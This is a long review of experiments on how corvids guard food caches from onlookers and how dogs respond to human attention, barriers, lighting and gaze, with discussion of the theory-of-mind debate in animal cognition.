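# How corvids and dogs respond to being watched, and what this suggests for training artificial agents

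## Food hiding, theft and the problem of showing that an animal knows what others see

Corvids are the crow family, which includes crows, ravens, rooks, magpies, nutcrackers and jays. Many of them hide food and come back for it later, which biologists call caching. A cache is one hidden item or its hiding place, and pilfering is stealing from another animal's cache. Experiments over the past 25 years have found that several corvids treat their caches differently when another bird can see them, and that pet dogs behave differently around a person who is paying attention. Psychologists disagree about why. The animal may represent the fact that somebody sees it, or it may have no notion of seeing and respond only to cues such as an open eye or a turned head, and to what usually follows them.

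### Why being seen is costly

Caching helps birds survive when food is short, and some species depend on it heavily. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clark's nutcracker, a North American corvid, can remember around 10,000 places where it has stored food. Scrub-jays are less specialised. They cache all year round and store many kinds of food, including dead insects, which rot much faster than nuts and seeds. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* describes how they also keep track of which items are still worth digging up.

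A corvid's food caches are vulnerable because other birds can watch it make them. Many corvids have observational spatial memory, which means they can remember where they saw another bird put its food and go to the spot later. Legg and Clayton (2014) point out in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers* that this makes corvid caches particularly easy for members of the same species to rob. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017) cite reports in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays* that wild corvids pilfer as soon as possible after the food is buried.

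Animals that store food do not always have this kind of memory. The great tit, a small European songbird, does not store food, but it can memorise where marsh tits hide theirs and return later to steal it. *Evidence against observational spatial memory for cache locations of conspecifics* (Urhan, Emilsson and Brodin, 2017) reports no sign of this ability in marsh tits given the same test, although they store food on a large scale. Corvids both store food and remember where others hide it, so any corvid neighbour could remember a cache and steal from it later.

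Eurasian jays can use hearing as well as sight to find another bird's caches. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025), a review of corvid senses and minds, reports that jays found more of another bird's caches after listening to it hide them. They also searched more in noisy gravel, where they had heard the bird caching, than in quiet sand.

When other ravens are around, ravens protect their caches by finishing them faster, placing them behind obstacles, delaying caching until rivals have left and staying away from caches they have already made, as *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) summarises. These precautions have drawbacks, since hurrying presumably means a poorer cover and waiting means carrying the food in the meantime. California scrub-jays prefer shaded, distant or screened places when another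 jay is watching. If they could not hide what they were doing, they may dig the food up after the onlooker has gone and hide it somewhere else, which is called re-caching (briefly surveyed in *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*). These precautions are wasted on a bird that cannot see, so a cacher that can tell when it is being watched saves both food and effort, whatever mental process it uses.

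### The animals in the experiments

Three corvids supply most of the evidence: the California scrub-jay (*Aphelocoma californica*), the Eurasian jay (*Garrulus glandarius*) and the common raven (*Corvus corax*).

In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton published an influential experiment on scrub-jays that moved their food after another jay had watched them hide it. They gave the species as *Aphelocoma coerulescens*, which is now the name of the Florida scrub-jay, a species Veit and colleagues list separately from the western scrub-jay. Ornithologists once used the name far more widely, even for birds in southern Mexico, so we cannot tell from the name alone which scrub-jay Emery and Clayton tested.

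Other evidence makes it almost certain that the birds in the 2001 experiment were western scrub-jays. Discover's *Who You Callin' "Bird Brain"?* recounts that Clayton's caching work began when she noticed wild scrub-jays on the Davis campus in California moving food they had hidden only minutes before. *Social cognition by food-caching corvids*, a later review by the same group (Clayton, Dally and Emery, 2007), presents the main 2001 result, that jays which have stolen food themselves take extra precautions, as a finding about western scrub-jays. Another review from the laboratory, *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson), gives the Latin name as *A. californica*, and the laboratory's more recent papers call the same species the California scrub-jay. The 2001 experiment should therefore not count as evidence about the Florida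 species.

Unlike corvids, pet dogs have a long evolutionary history of living alongside people, and the onlooker in a dog experiment is usually a human, who may be helping the dog get food or forbidding the dog to take it. Dogs take account of whether a person's eyes are open, which way the person is facing, whether a barrier blocks the view and whether the room is lit. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) review this evidence in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* and describe dogs as having a good grasp of the cues that go with seeing. That grasp does not by itself show that dogs understand seeing.

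### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

A jay about to bury a nut might stop digging because a rival perched nearby has its head pointed at the jay. The jay would then be responding to a gaze cue, a visible sign of where another animal is looking, and a stuffed bird with glass eyes might produce the same response.

If a log blocks the rival's view of one patch of ground, a jay that represents what the rival currently sees would treat that patch as hidden, even though the jay can see both the patch and the rival's head.

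Representing what another animal knows also involves taking its past into account. Two rivals might return to the place where a nut is buried, when only one of them watched the burial. Their postures are now identical, so a jay that expects only the witness to go for the nut is using some information about what that bird saw earlier.

The last ability is representing another animal's false belief. In the test case, a rival watches a jay bury a nut and leaves, the jay moves the nut, and the rival comes back. A jay with this ability would expect the rival to dig in the old place, because it would understand that the rival still believes the nut is there.

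Psychologists group the last three under the name "theory of mind", the capacity to think about other minds, but an animal could have some of them without the others. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who study great apes, distinguished understanding what others know from understanding that others can hold false beliefs. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes their 2008 conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably don't understand false belief. Later eye-tracking work has made the second part of that conclusion less certain for apes. Lonardo and colleagues report that apes watching a film looked ahead in a way that fits an actor's false belief about where an object was.

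There may also be an ability that falls between reacting to cues and thinking about minds. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly call it minimal theory of mind, and Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes its parts. An agent "encounters" an object when the object is within its field, which depends on factors such as distance, lighting and the direction the agent is facing. It "registers" the object at a place if that is where it last encountered it, and then acts as if the object were still there. An animal that kept track of encounters and registrations could expect the returning rival to dig in the empty spot without having any concept of belief. Butterfill and Apperly compare this to the way an animal can escape being poisoned by rotting meat because it avoids the smell, without knowing anything about toxicity.

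### The logical problem

In 1979 Guy Woodruff and David Premack reported an experiment in which chimpanzees saw food go into one of two containers that they could not reach. A trainer then came in and searched wherever the chimpanzee seemed to be pointing. A trainer dressed in green handed over any food he found, while a trainer dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to direct the green trainer to the food and the white trainer to the empty container. Pointing to the empty container was rewarded when the trainer wore white, so a chimpanzee could learn to do it without thinking about what the trainer believed, even though it looks like an attempt to deceive.

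Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling*, press this sort of doubt against the whole field. Povinelli had made a similar case with Jennifer Vonk in *Chimpanzee minds*, where they argued that assuming a theory of mind in chimpanzees adds no explanatory power. Other writers came to call the difficulty the "logical problem". For seeing, it runs like this:

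1. Nobody can observe another's seeing. An animal that represents "she sees the food" has to get there from something observable, such as open eyes, a head turned towards the food and nothing in between.
2. The thought is useful only if it helps the animal to predict behaviour, for instance that she will go for the food.
3. So the animal must already be able to detect the cue, and it must have some way of connecting the cue with what she will do.
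4. An animal with that connection could go straight from cue to prediction. It would act in the same way at the same moment and never represent seeing at all.
5. An experimenter who changes what the other animal can see by changing the cue has therefore changed both things at once, and success in the test fits either account.

The direct route in step 4 is behaviour reading, in which an animal predicts what another will do from visible cues and learned or inherited rules, without representing the other's mental states. The other route involves attribution of seeing, in which the animal represents that another does or does not see something, beyond the cues that indicate it. Heyes stresses that a behaviour reader could still reason abstractly about postures and lines of sight, and that the dispute is about what the animal represents, not the kind of processing it uses.

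The same problem arises with chimpanzees. In 2001 Tomasello's group in Leipzig placed a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure. A person hid food behind one of two barriers, where afterwards only the subordinate could see it. The dominant's door was either open or closed during the hiding. Both animals then entered, with a head start for the subordinate. Subordinates seemed more likely to get the food when the dominant's door had been closed, and also when a different dominant replaced the one that had been watching. The group took this as evidence that chimpanzees understand something about how seeing leads to knowing.

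Heyes suggests that the subordinate could behave the same way by following a rule that a competitor who was visible while the food was being hidden will get it. The rule can apply to a particular individual, which would explain the replacement result. It can also rely on memory, so keeping the dominant's gaze out of view later does not rule it out. Heyes also notes that a dominant that knows where the food is may head for it faster and deter the subordinate, which would then be reacting to the dominant's current behaviour. A better-controlled experiment could remove this second problem, but the rule would still explain the results.

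Tests of false belief have the same problem. Heyes quotes the psychologist Josef Perner's rule that a person who saw an object go into one place, and did not look when it moved to another, will go to the first place to get it. Anyone who followed that rule would pass the standard test.

Most experiments cannot distinguish mindreading from behaviour reading, so none of this shows that animals are behaviour readers. Both camps have tried to settle the question by appealing to simplicity. *Snipping or Editing?*, an essay on parsimony in the chimpanzee debate, lays out the two positions. Supporters of mindreading point out that a single mental state unifies many behaviours that would otherwise each need a rule. Povinelli and Vonk answer that the mindreading account needs the behaviour rules anyway, so the mental states it adds can be snipped off.

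Heyes objects that any "if this, then that" rule a researcher can think up counts as a rival explanation, usually with no evidence that the animal has ever learned it. She also points out that no experiment could solve a truly logical problem, yet several researchers who call this problem "logical" go on to propose experiments. Her point seems right. Step 4 establishes that a direct route is possible, but whether a given animal could have learned the rule it would need is an empirical question, and an experimenter can make that more or less likely.

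### Whiten's intervening variable

In the 1990s, the psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a way to show that an animal knows what others see. He developed it in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* and returned to it in *Humans are not alone in computing how others see the world* (2013). The idea comes from how psychologists explain behaviour. Going hours without water, eating dry food or being injected with salt solution each makes a rat press a lever faster for water, drink more, and tolerate more bitter quinine in what it drinks. Psychologists suppose that all these causes raise one internal state, thirst, and that all the effects depend on it, rather than listing a separate link from every cause to every effect. They call such a state an intervening variable.

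Whiten's suggestion is that a mindreading animal does the same with its companions. In his example an animal, A, is dealing with another, B, and there is food at a place X. A third animal, C, may be involved:

```
CUES                          INTERNAL STATE          RESPONSES

B watched C hide food at X --+                   +--> B is a rival: no use racing to X
                             |   "B knows food   |
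B hid food at X -------------+-->  is at X"   ---+--> B is a rival: no use acting as if
                             |                   |    X were empty until B leaves
B watches C glance at X -----+                   +--> B is a partner: no need to signal

that there is food at X
```

A needs six links with the shared state in the middle. Without it, A would need nine, one from each cue to each response. In general, *m* cues and *n* responses need *m* × *n* direct links but only *m* + *n* through a shared state, so ten of each would need twenty links instead of a hundred. The difference grows as social life gets more complicated, which gives some reason to think that evolution or learning might produce a shared state. It does not show that any particular animal has one. In *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck similarly argues that formal measures that trade a model's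 fit against its complexity show the advantages of an intervening variable but don't provide a way to test for one.

Testing for an intervening variable requires a new cue. If the cue feeds into the shared state, every response that depends on that state should change at once, each in the way that suits the situation. An animal with separate links would have to learn how the new cue connects to each response. Evidence for the intervening variable would therefore be that the animal shows the same set of responses to a cue that looks unlike the familiar ones and that it has never had the chance to connect with the outcome.

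Heyes doubts that this is as decisive as it sounds. She imagines a chimpanzee called Arthur who already responds properly when B has hidden food or watched it being hidden. Arthur now sees B watching C glance repeatedly at X, and he slows his approach to X, although he has never lost food to B after seeing such glances. That would seem to satisfy Whiten. But the glancing may look enough like the hiding scenes that Arthur responds to both in the same way. Or he may have seen glancing and hiding together in the past, since animals that hide food tend to look at the spot before and after. Glancing would then remind him of hiding, and he would respond to it as he had learned to respond to hiding. Rats form such indirect associations in the laboratory.

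She also thinks the diagram may ask for too much. Read literally, its middle box contains a thought about B's attitude to a proposition, which is the full human ability. Bugnyar and colleagues read it more modestly, as a common internal code that groups various causes and effects, and they note that at least some sceptics accept it as a benchmark. On that reading, the box could equally contain "B can see this", the state that matters most to a bird with food to hide.

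Corvids that cache food respond to being watched by hurrying, waiting, using barriers, and moving the food later. It is unclear whether a single internal state drives all of these behaviours or each has its own trigger, as in computer models that produce re-caching from simple rules and stress. Heyes's objection implies that a test needs a cue that resembles a watching animal as little as possible. The subject should have learned how the cue affects seeing only through its own experience of looking. Two designs try to meet these requirements. In one, ravens hear a rival behind a wall with an open peephole. In the other, which Heyes proposed, the subject first tries on goggles that it later sees another individual wearing.

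## How dogs tell whether a person is paying attention

Dogs are easier to test than jays because the onlooker is a person, whom the experimenter can ask to shut her eyes, turn round or sit in the dark. In most experiments, a person forbids the dog to take food or tells it to lie down, and the researchers see whether it disobeys more readily when she isn't looking. In others, the dog begs for food or fetches something, and the researchers record whom it approaches and from which side.

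*Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans* (Call, Bräuer and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment with 12 dogs. A woman put a piece of dry dog food on the floor and forbade the dog to take it. Depending on the trial, she then watched the dog throughout, left the room, sat with her back turned, played a handheld computer game, or sat facing the dog with her eyes closed. When she watched, the dogs took less food, approached it less directly, and more often sat instead of lying down.

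According to *Obey or Not Obey* (Schwab and Huber, 2006), which reports a similar later experiment, the dogs took more food in all the unwatched conditions. But they took it faster only when the woman's eyes were closed, so the evidence is weakest for the computer game and the turned back. This is odd, since a turned back is much easier to notice than closed eyes, but with 12 dogs it may just be noise. The woman mostly did not react to what the dogs did, so they had little chance to learn during the experiment which postures were safe, though they could have learned that at home.

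Schwab and Huber moved the test into the owners' living rooms and used each dog's favourite food. They started with 41 dogs and kept 16 that usually obeyed a command to lie down but would take food when left alone with it. The owner told the dog to lie down and then spent a minute looking at the dog, reading a book, watching television with head turned away, reading with back turned, or out of the room. Each dog had 30 trials, ten of them with food 1.5 metres away. Schwab and Huber predicted that the less attention the owner paid, the more often or sooner the dogs would get up.

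### Leaving the room and turning away

The owner's absence had the most reliable effect. With food on the floor, the dogs got up sooner and more often when the owner had left the room than when the owner was watching. A dog hardly needs to understand attention to do this, because an owner who has left also can't stop it.

Turning away had a less consistent effect. When there was no food, Schwab and Huber's dogs got up sooner if the person's back was turned, but there was no clear difference when food was in front of them. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) account for body orientation but not visual barriers* (2014), MacLean and colleagues report that dogs followed a pointing gesture 62% of the time when the person faced them and 55% when her back was turned. Virányi and colleagues found in 2004 that dogs obeyed a command more promptly when the person giving it faced them than when she faced empty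 space or a second person. Huber and Lonardo review these experiments and many others in *Canine perspective‑taking* (2023).

How much body orientation matters also depends on what the dog is doing. Researchers in Budapest had 17 dogs fetch things for owners who faced them or turned their backs. When the owner sat in a chair or on the ground and the dog had to bring a personal object, the dogs usually carried it round to the owner's front, although they were slower and hesitated more when the owner had turned away. In a ball game they rarely did this, and only two of the 17 brought the ball to the front more often than chance would predict. An earlier experiment found that dogs do take a ball round to a person's front, but it tested only two dogs.

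The Budapest team suggested that habit explains the difference. Many owners pick up the ball from wherever the dog drops it, so the dog has no reason to care which way they face. Failure in the ball game therefore doesn't show that a dog cannot tell a person's front from their back, and success in the other tasks might also come from habit.

### A person who is busy with something else

A person reading or watching television may have her body turned towards the dog and only her head or eyes pointing elsewhere. Schwab and Huber's dogs did not get up more often in these conditions than when the owner watched them, and across all the trials they did not get up sooner. But when the researchers looked separately at trials in which the dog got up and ate the food, they found that the dogs got up sooner when the owner was reading or watching television than when the owner was looking at them.

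This is weak evidence. The researchers compared being watched with each of four other conditions in three ways, making 12 comparisons, so one of the less striking differences could easily be due to chance. In trials without food, the share in which the dogs stayed down for the full minute fell from one condition to the next as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. Huber's experiment with Schwab therefore does not support the claim in his later review of reasoning in dogs, *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026), that dogs obey exactly in line with how attentive the person is.

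### The head and the eyes

Begging tests make it easier to separate the effect of a person's eyes from that of the rest of the body. The Budapest team let 19 dogs choose between two women who were each holding a sandwich. In one test, both women sat facing the dog. One wore a blindfold over her eyes, while the other wore hers on her forehead and tried to make eye contact. The dogs begged from the woman with visible eyes more often than expected by chance, although they got food whichever woman they chose.

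In the other test the women sat at a table, side-on to the dog. One turned her head towards the dog and the other turned hers away. The dogs chose the woman facing them more reliably than they had chosen the woman with visible eyes, even though they got no food this time. Head direction therefore seems to be the stronger cue, but the tests also differed in other ways, such as whether the dog knew the women.

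The fetching tests also gave some evidence that dogs notice eyes. When the owner was facing them, the dogs approached more hesitantly if a blindfold covered the owner's eyes than if it was on the forehead. When the owner's back was turned and the dogs couldn't see where the blindfold was, its position made no difference. The dogs may have understood that the owner could not see them, or they may have been wary of a face without visible eyes.

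Many animals react to eyes, including some that few people would credit with a theory of mind. For prey, being looked at is a good sign of danger. Schwab and Huber describe experiments in which black iguanas fled earlier from an approaching person whose face was visible than from one whose hair covered it. Hognose snakes, which play dead when threatened, took longer to recover if a person was looking at them.

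Dogs also communicate differently when a person is paying attention. In 2017 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that human attention affects dogs' facial expressions, and Huber and Lonardo group this with evidence that dogs communicate more once a person has made eye contact. A dog might move its face because it understands that the person can see it, or because it has learned that facial expressions get a response only from someone who is looking. People do reward some expressions. Bräuer (2021), in *Perspectives on Dog–Human Interactions*, cites work showing that people prefer dogs that often raise their inner eyebrows. Attention might also excite the dog, making its face move more.

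### Barriers that block the view

In the tests so far, something about the person changed whenever her attention did, but a barrier can block her view without changing where she looks. In *Visual perspective taking in dogs (Canis familiaris) in the presence of barriers*, Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2004) put forbidden food near a barrier that, depending on its position and orientation, either hid the food from the person or left it in her view. According to Huber and Lonardo, who read the percentages off the original graphs, the ten dogs ate the food in about 80% of trials when the barrier hid it and 56% when it did not.

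The dogs might simply have felt safer with something solid between them and the person. So Bräuer and colleagues tested 17 dogs with three barriers:

| Barrier | What it hid from the person | Trials in which the dogs ate the food |
|---|---|---|
| Large | The dog's approach and its eating | 76% |
| Large, with a window | The approach only | 69% |
| Small | The eating only | 63% |

The dogs took less food when the large barrier had a window than when it didn't, though both versions stood between dog and person. This counts against the idea that the dogs just wanted an obstacle in the way. However, the difference was only seven percentage points, and the window also let the dog see the person's eyes. Bräuer and colleagues thought it unlikely that seeing her eyes deterred the dogs, because the dogs should then have stopped short when they reached the window, and they hesitated no more there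 than at the small barrier.

In 2017, Heberlein and colleagues gave 171 dogs a choice between two forbidden treats, one behind an opaque barrier and one behind a transparent one, so that the owner could see only the second. About 64% of the dogs first stole the treat that the owner couldn't see. Sight hounds, sledge dogs and other breeds that work independently showed this preference, but shepherds, retrievers and other breeds that work closely with people did not.

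Dogs seem to ignore whether a barrier blocks a person's view when they follow her pointing gesture. In one of MacLean's experiments, a person pointed vaguely towards two containers. The dogs chose the one behind a transparent barrier in 48% of trials when it was the only one she could see, and in 49% when she could see both. In another experiment, dogs chose the nearer container in 90% of trials when it was the only one she could see, and in 83% when it was not. Huber and Lonardo suggest the gesture may have been too vague. The person had also put food in both containers beforehand, so the dogs had reason to think she knew about both.

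### Which toy does she mean?

Dogs may respond to barriers without taking the person's perspective, which would mean acting on what the person can see when this differs from the dog's own view. They could instead use an egocentric strategy and act on what they can see themselves. Lines of sight run both ways, so if a person can see a piece of food through a window, a dog with its nose at the food can usually see the person. A dog that avoids eating wherever it can see a face will therefore mostly avoid eating where the person can see it.

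*Domestic dogs are sensitive to a human's perspective* (Kaminski, Braeuer and colleagues, 2009) used a fetching task instead of a stealing task. Two toys were placed on the dog's side of two small barriers, one opaque and one transparent. A person sat on the other side, where she could see only the toy behind the transparent barrier, and said "Bring it here!" without indicating either toy. The dog could see both. In one control condition, the person sat in the same place with her back turned and could see neither toy. In the other, she sat on the dog's side and could see both.

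The 47 dogs chose the toy behind the transparent barrier in about 73% of trials when it was the only toy the person could see, compared with about 62% when her back was turned and 52% when she sat on the dogs' side. The difference between the last two conditions, which were controls, was not reliable. The effect of what she could see appeared only when the toys looked different from each other.

Perspective taking predicts this pattern. The person can ask only for a toy she can see, so the dog should bring that one, and in the controls it has no reason to prefer either. What an egocentric strategy predicts depends on how the dog uses its own view:

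- If the dog assumes that the person sees whatever it sees, it should treat the toys alike in every condition. The result rules this out.
- If it goes wherever it can see the person, it should choose the transparent barrier when she faces it. But it should do so just as often when her back is turned, because her back is still visible through the barrier. The dogs did so less often.
- If it goes wherever it can see her face, it should choose the transparent barrier only when she sits opposite and faces it. From the dog's own side her face is in view wherever it goes. This is what the dogs did.

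So the experiment rules out the simplest egocentric strategies but not the last one. Many dogs are used to bringing things to people's faces, and such a dog might well pick the toy from which it can see a face. In a second experiment, Kaminski and colleagues found no sign that dogs took account of what a person had seen a moment earlier. Researchers have studied this question further with knower-guesser tests.

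### Stealing in the dark

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter needs situations in which a person can see but can't be seen, or the reverse. Lighting can create them. A person sitting in the dark can see a lit dish on the floor although the dog can't see her, while a person under a lamp may be unable to see a dish in the dark. Kaminski, Pitsch and Tomasello (2013) used this difference in *Dogs steal in the dark*. They began by conceding that reactions to certain stimuli could explain all the existing evidence of visual perspective taking in dogs.

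In their first experiment a person forbade each of 28 dogs to take some food. One spotlight could light the person and another could light the food. The percentages come from Huber and Lonardo's review:

| What was lit | Could the dog see the person? | Could the person see the food? | Trials in which the dogs stole the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and food | Yes | Yes | 41% |
| Person only | Yes | No | 66% |
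| Food only | No | Yes | 60% |
| Neither | No | No | 83% |

National Geographic (2013) reported that dogs were four times as likely to steal when the room was dark, but by these figures they were about twice as likely. Comparing the room with both lights on and both lights off cannot show which account is right, because both accounts predict more stealing in the dark. The dog and the person can each see what matters when both lights are on, and neither can when both are off.

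The two strategies predict different behaviour when only the person or only the food is lit. A dog using the egocentric strategy steals when it can't see the person, so it should steal more when only the food is lit. A dog that takes the person's perspective should steal more when only the person is lit. The dogs stole in 66% of trials with only the person lit and 60% with only the food lit, which only very slightly favours perspective taking.

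The rest of the table doesn't fit either account well. Lighting the food reduced stealing by 23 to 25 percentage points, but lighting the person also reduced it by 17 to 19 points, which shouldn't have happened if only the person's view of the food mattered. The results would look much the same if dogs simply became more cautious as the room got brighter. A later experiment in the same study fits this explanation, since the overall level of light seemed to affect whether the dogs stole at all.

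The stronger evidence is that the dogs waited longer before stealing when the food was lit than when only the person was lit, which is the reverse of what the egocentric strategy predicts. In the later experiment, dogs again waited longer when the food was lit, whether or not the person was lit. Twelve dogs also took a control test in which the person left the room, and they took lit food sooner than unlit food. So a general dislike of lit food does not explain why the dogs waited when a person was there.

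This also makes it unlikely that dogs in the dark just forgot about the person, since a dog that had forgotten her would have no reason to hesitate over lit food while she sat in the dark. The Scientist's *The Understanding Dog* reports that the researchers considered and rejected this possibility. Kaminski told National Geographic that whether the dogs could see the person made no difference to their behaviour, but this describes their timing better than how often they stole.

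A behaviour reader could still do this by following a rule such as "when a person is around, taking food from a bright spot gets me into trouble". Dogs may have had some chance to learn it at home, where people notice food disappearing from a lit kitchen more often than from a dark one. But the rule has to depend on whether the food is lit, regardless of whether the person is, and at home both are usually lit or dark together. Nobody has shown that dogs learn such a rule, so Heyes's complaint about rules that researchers merely think up applies here.

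Huber considers it obvious that the dogs went by whether they themselves could be seen. Kaminski was more careful, and The Border Mail's *Dogs 'may understand human mind'* quotes her as saying that "we still can't be completely sure" whether dogs have a truly flexible understanding of minds. Her caution seems right, because although the timing favours perspective taking, the stealing rates could largely reflect brightness.

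### Cues that dogs learn at home

In *Can your dog read your mind*, Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2011) examined which cues work for which animals. They found that dogs are more sensitive to visible signs that a person can't see them when they encounter those signs in their home environment. Some dogs do poorly on these tests. Grey wolves also responded to human attention under some conditions, which bears on whether domestication produced the ability.

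Whiten's test for an intervening variable depends on how an animal responds to new cues, and Udell's dogs did best with cues they already knew. The dogs therefore seem more likely to have learned about each posture or object separately than to have a general understanding of seeing. Schwab and Huber also thought their dogs had probably learned that owners who turn away tend not to notice misbehaviour.

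However, even an animal with a concept of seeing depends on visible cues and may have to learn them. Better performance with familiar cues therefore shows that experience matters, but not what the dog has learned from it. Udell's results still make it harder to use success with an everyday cue as evidence of anything more than learning.

Huber and Lonardo argue that learning particular cues can't explain everything, because dogs have solved many variations of these tasks immediately, without training. One of their examples is a 2010 study in which Kundey and colleagues forbade 20 dogs to take food from two containers that looked the same. Taking food from one made noise, while taking it from the other was silent. All the dogs went to the silent container when the person was looking away, but only 40% did when she was looking at them. Shelter dogs behaved the same way, which suggests that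 the result doesn't depend on a comfortable life with an owner.

The dogs avoided the noise only when it could give them away, so they were combining what the person could hear with where she was looking. A dog that had merely learned to avoid noise near people would have gone to the silent container in both conditions. But each dog had only one trial, and a pet could have learned at home to be quiet behind people's backs. The shelter dogs' behavior is harder to explain this way, unless they had once been pets.

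Juliane Bräuer, who worked on several of these experiments, takes a position between the two. Her 2021 thesis concludes that dogs use "certain strategies" to assess what a person can perceive, and calls them excellent learners with extensive experience of people. Part of her evidence is that dogs did not hide a visible approach from a person they couldn't see. Bräuer, Keckeisen and colleagues designed that test, reported in *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, because earlier work had not ruled out the egocentric strategy.

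Huber and Lonardo accept that tests of attention have always changed something the dog could observe, such as whether the person's eyes were visible. They call for experiments in which the person behaves identically in both conditions, with the same posture and open eyes, but can see the important object in only one. To pass, a dog would have to work out where her line of sight leads and what blocks it.

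## Following another's gaze into the distance and around obstacles

To track what a person or a rival can see, an animal needs some way to trace where their line of sight leads. Researchers test for this by having a demonstrator stare at something and recording where the subject looks or goes. In *Gaze following*, Zeiträg, Jensen and Osvath (2022) review such experiments on fish, reptiles, birds and mammals. They distinguish following gaze into the distance, in which an animal turns to look in the direction another is looking, from following gaze geometrically, in which it moves around a barrier to see what the other is looking at behind it.

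In nearly all of this work, "gaze" means the direction of the head. Birds can switch between looking sideways with one eye and forwards with both, so a raven's beak is a better guide to what it is looking at than its small, dark eyes. *Gaze tracking of large-billed crows (Corvus macrorhynchos) in a motion capture system* notes that earlier corvid studies inferred attention from head direction, although nobody had worked out in detail how these birds point their heads at a target.

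### Why a barrier makes the task harder

An animal can follow another's gaze without knowing where the other's line of sight ends or that the other sees anything. It can simply line up its head with the other's and keep looking until something catches its eye. Babies younger than ten months follow an adult's turned head just as readily when the adult's eyes are closed. Red-footed tortoises look up when another tortoise does, and archerfish spit faster at a target if they have just seen a picture of a fish facing it. Zeiträg and colleagues suggest that an evolutionarily old brain pathway shared by all vertebrates produces these quick responses.

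This method fails when there is a barrier in the way, because an animal that only copies the demonstrator's head direction ends up looking at its own side of the barrier. To see what the demonstrator sees, it has to do more:

1. It extends the demonstrator's line of sight to a place that it cannot see itself.
2. It allows for the fact that the barrier blocks its own view of that place but not the demonstrator's.
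3. It moves to a spot from which it can see the place.

Northern bald ibises seem to lack at least one of these steps. Loretto, Schloegl and Bugnyar (2010) found that the birds readily looked up when another ibis did. When the other ibis looked behind a barrier, the birds looked at the barrier but did not walk around it.

Going around the barrier therefore requires some representation of how lines of sight run through space, but the animal need not think of the demonstrator as seeing anything. Range and Virányi (2011), in *Development of Gaze Following Abilities in Wolves (Canis Lupus)*, point out that an animal could succeed either by representing the other's visual perspective or by learning how barriers affect what can be seen. An animal that has often found something interesting behind rocks when its companions looked past them could learn to check there. Heyes's account allows for this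 kind of behaviour reader, which has a good grasp of geometry.

### Ravens and rooks

Bugnyar, Stöwe and Heinrich (2004), in *Ravens, Corvus corax, follow gaze direction of humans around obstacles*, tested hand-raised ravens with a human experimenter. The ravens looked up when the experimenter did, and when the experimenter looked behind a visual barrier, they moved to where they could see the far side. They followed upward looks as fledglings, at about eight weeks, but did not consistently look behind barriers before six months. The team concluded only that older ravens may be able to project another's line of sight into the distance, and left open how much mental meaning, if any, the birds attach to it.

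A later experiment confirms the early age for look-ups. *Differential responses to con- and allospecific visual cues in juvenile ravens* reports that young ravens began to follow the gaze of both humans and other ravens reliably between 51 and 60 days of age. They occasionally looked where their siblings were looking from 30 days, before they left the nest. Christian Schloegl and colleagues had reported in 2007 that young ravens responded to each other about seven weeks before they responded to a person. The newer experiment found no such delay, but its sample was small, so it could have missed one.

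Ravens start following look-ups about four months before they start looking behind barriers, and there are two main explanations for the gap. One is that the abilities become useful at different ages. Looking up when others do may reveal a predator, which matters to a fledgling at once, whereas looking behind things may reveal food, which its parents still provide. Zeiträg and colleagues think it more likely that the two abilities depend on different cognitive processes, because rooks, chimpanzees, wolves and human infants develop them in the same order. But a six-month-old raven has also had months to learn what it finds when it walks around things, so learning could explain the order equally well.

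Ravens start hiding behind barriers when they cache at about the same age as they start looking behind barriers to follow another's gaze. Both abilities might depend on the same understanding of barriers, though many things change in a young raven at that age. *Social attention across development in common ravens and carrion/hooded crows* (2025) recorded how ten crows and nine ravens used barriers around different companions, from fledging to 18 months. It did not test gaze following, so it cannot show whether birds that hide early also look behind barriers early. Miller and colleagues list gaze following among the best-covered topics in corvid cognitive development, but their search of 20 years of research found only 47 papers across all topics.

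### Wolves

Range and Virányi tested nine hand-raised wolves. In the barrier task, a helper held the wolf on one side of a wooden board or a large rock. A demonstrator in line with the barrier then looked either at the wolf's side or at the side it couldn't see, and the helper let the wolf go. A wolf that simply liked exploring would have gone around the barrier equally soon in both cases. The demonstrator was either a person or a dog the wolves had grown up with.

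At four months, the wolves as a group showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of trial. At six months, seven of the nine went around sooner when the dog looked at the far side, and eight did when the person looked there. The wolves had already followed a person's sideways look into the distance at 14 weeks, the youngest age Range and Virányi tested.

Wolves and ravens reacted in opposite ways when the demonstrator repeatedly looked at nothing of interest. Ravens soon stopped responding to look-ups but kept checking behind a barrier for all five trials. The wolves kept following sideways looks for ten trials, but all of them stopped checking behind the barrier within ten. Four of them checked only once, although they had found food there.

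Range and Virányi take these patterns as further evidence that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. That seems too strong, since one ability fades quickly in ravens and the other does in wolves. The difference may reflect how useful each kind of look is to the species. A raven that finds nothing behind a barrier may suspect that the item is buried, whereas a wolf watching its pack may learn something new from every glance. The procedure may also have contributed, because the wolves got food for making eye contact before each sideways look and so had a reason to keep watching the experimenter.

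### Ravens don't use gaze to find hidden food

In an object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers and then indicates the right one, for instance by looking at it. *Do common ravens (Corvus corax) rely on human or conspecific gaze cues* (2008) reports that ravens reliably chose a container that a person touched but hardly used pointing or gaze. According to Zeiträg and colleagues, gaze did not help even when the experimenter knelt close to the container and stared at it. The ravens also performed at chance when they could watch another raven that knew where the food was.

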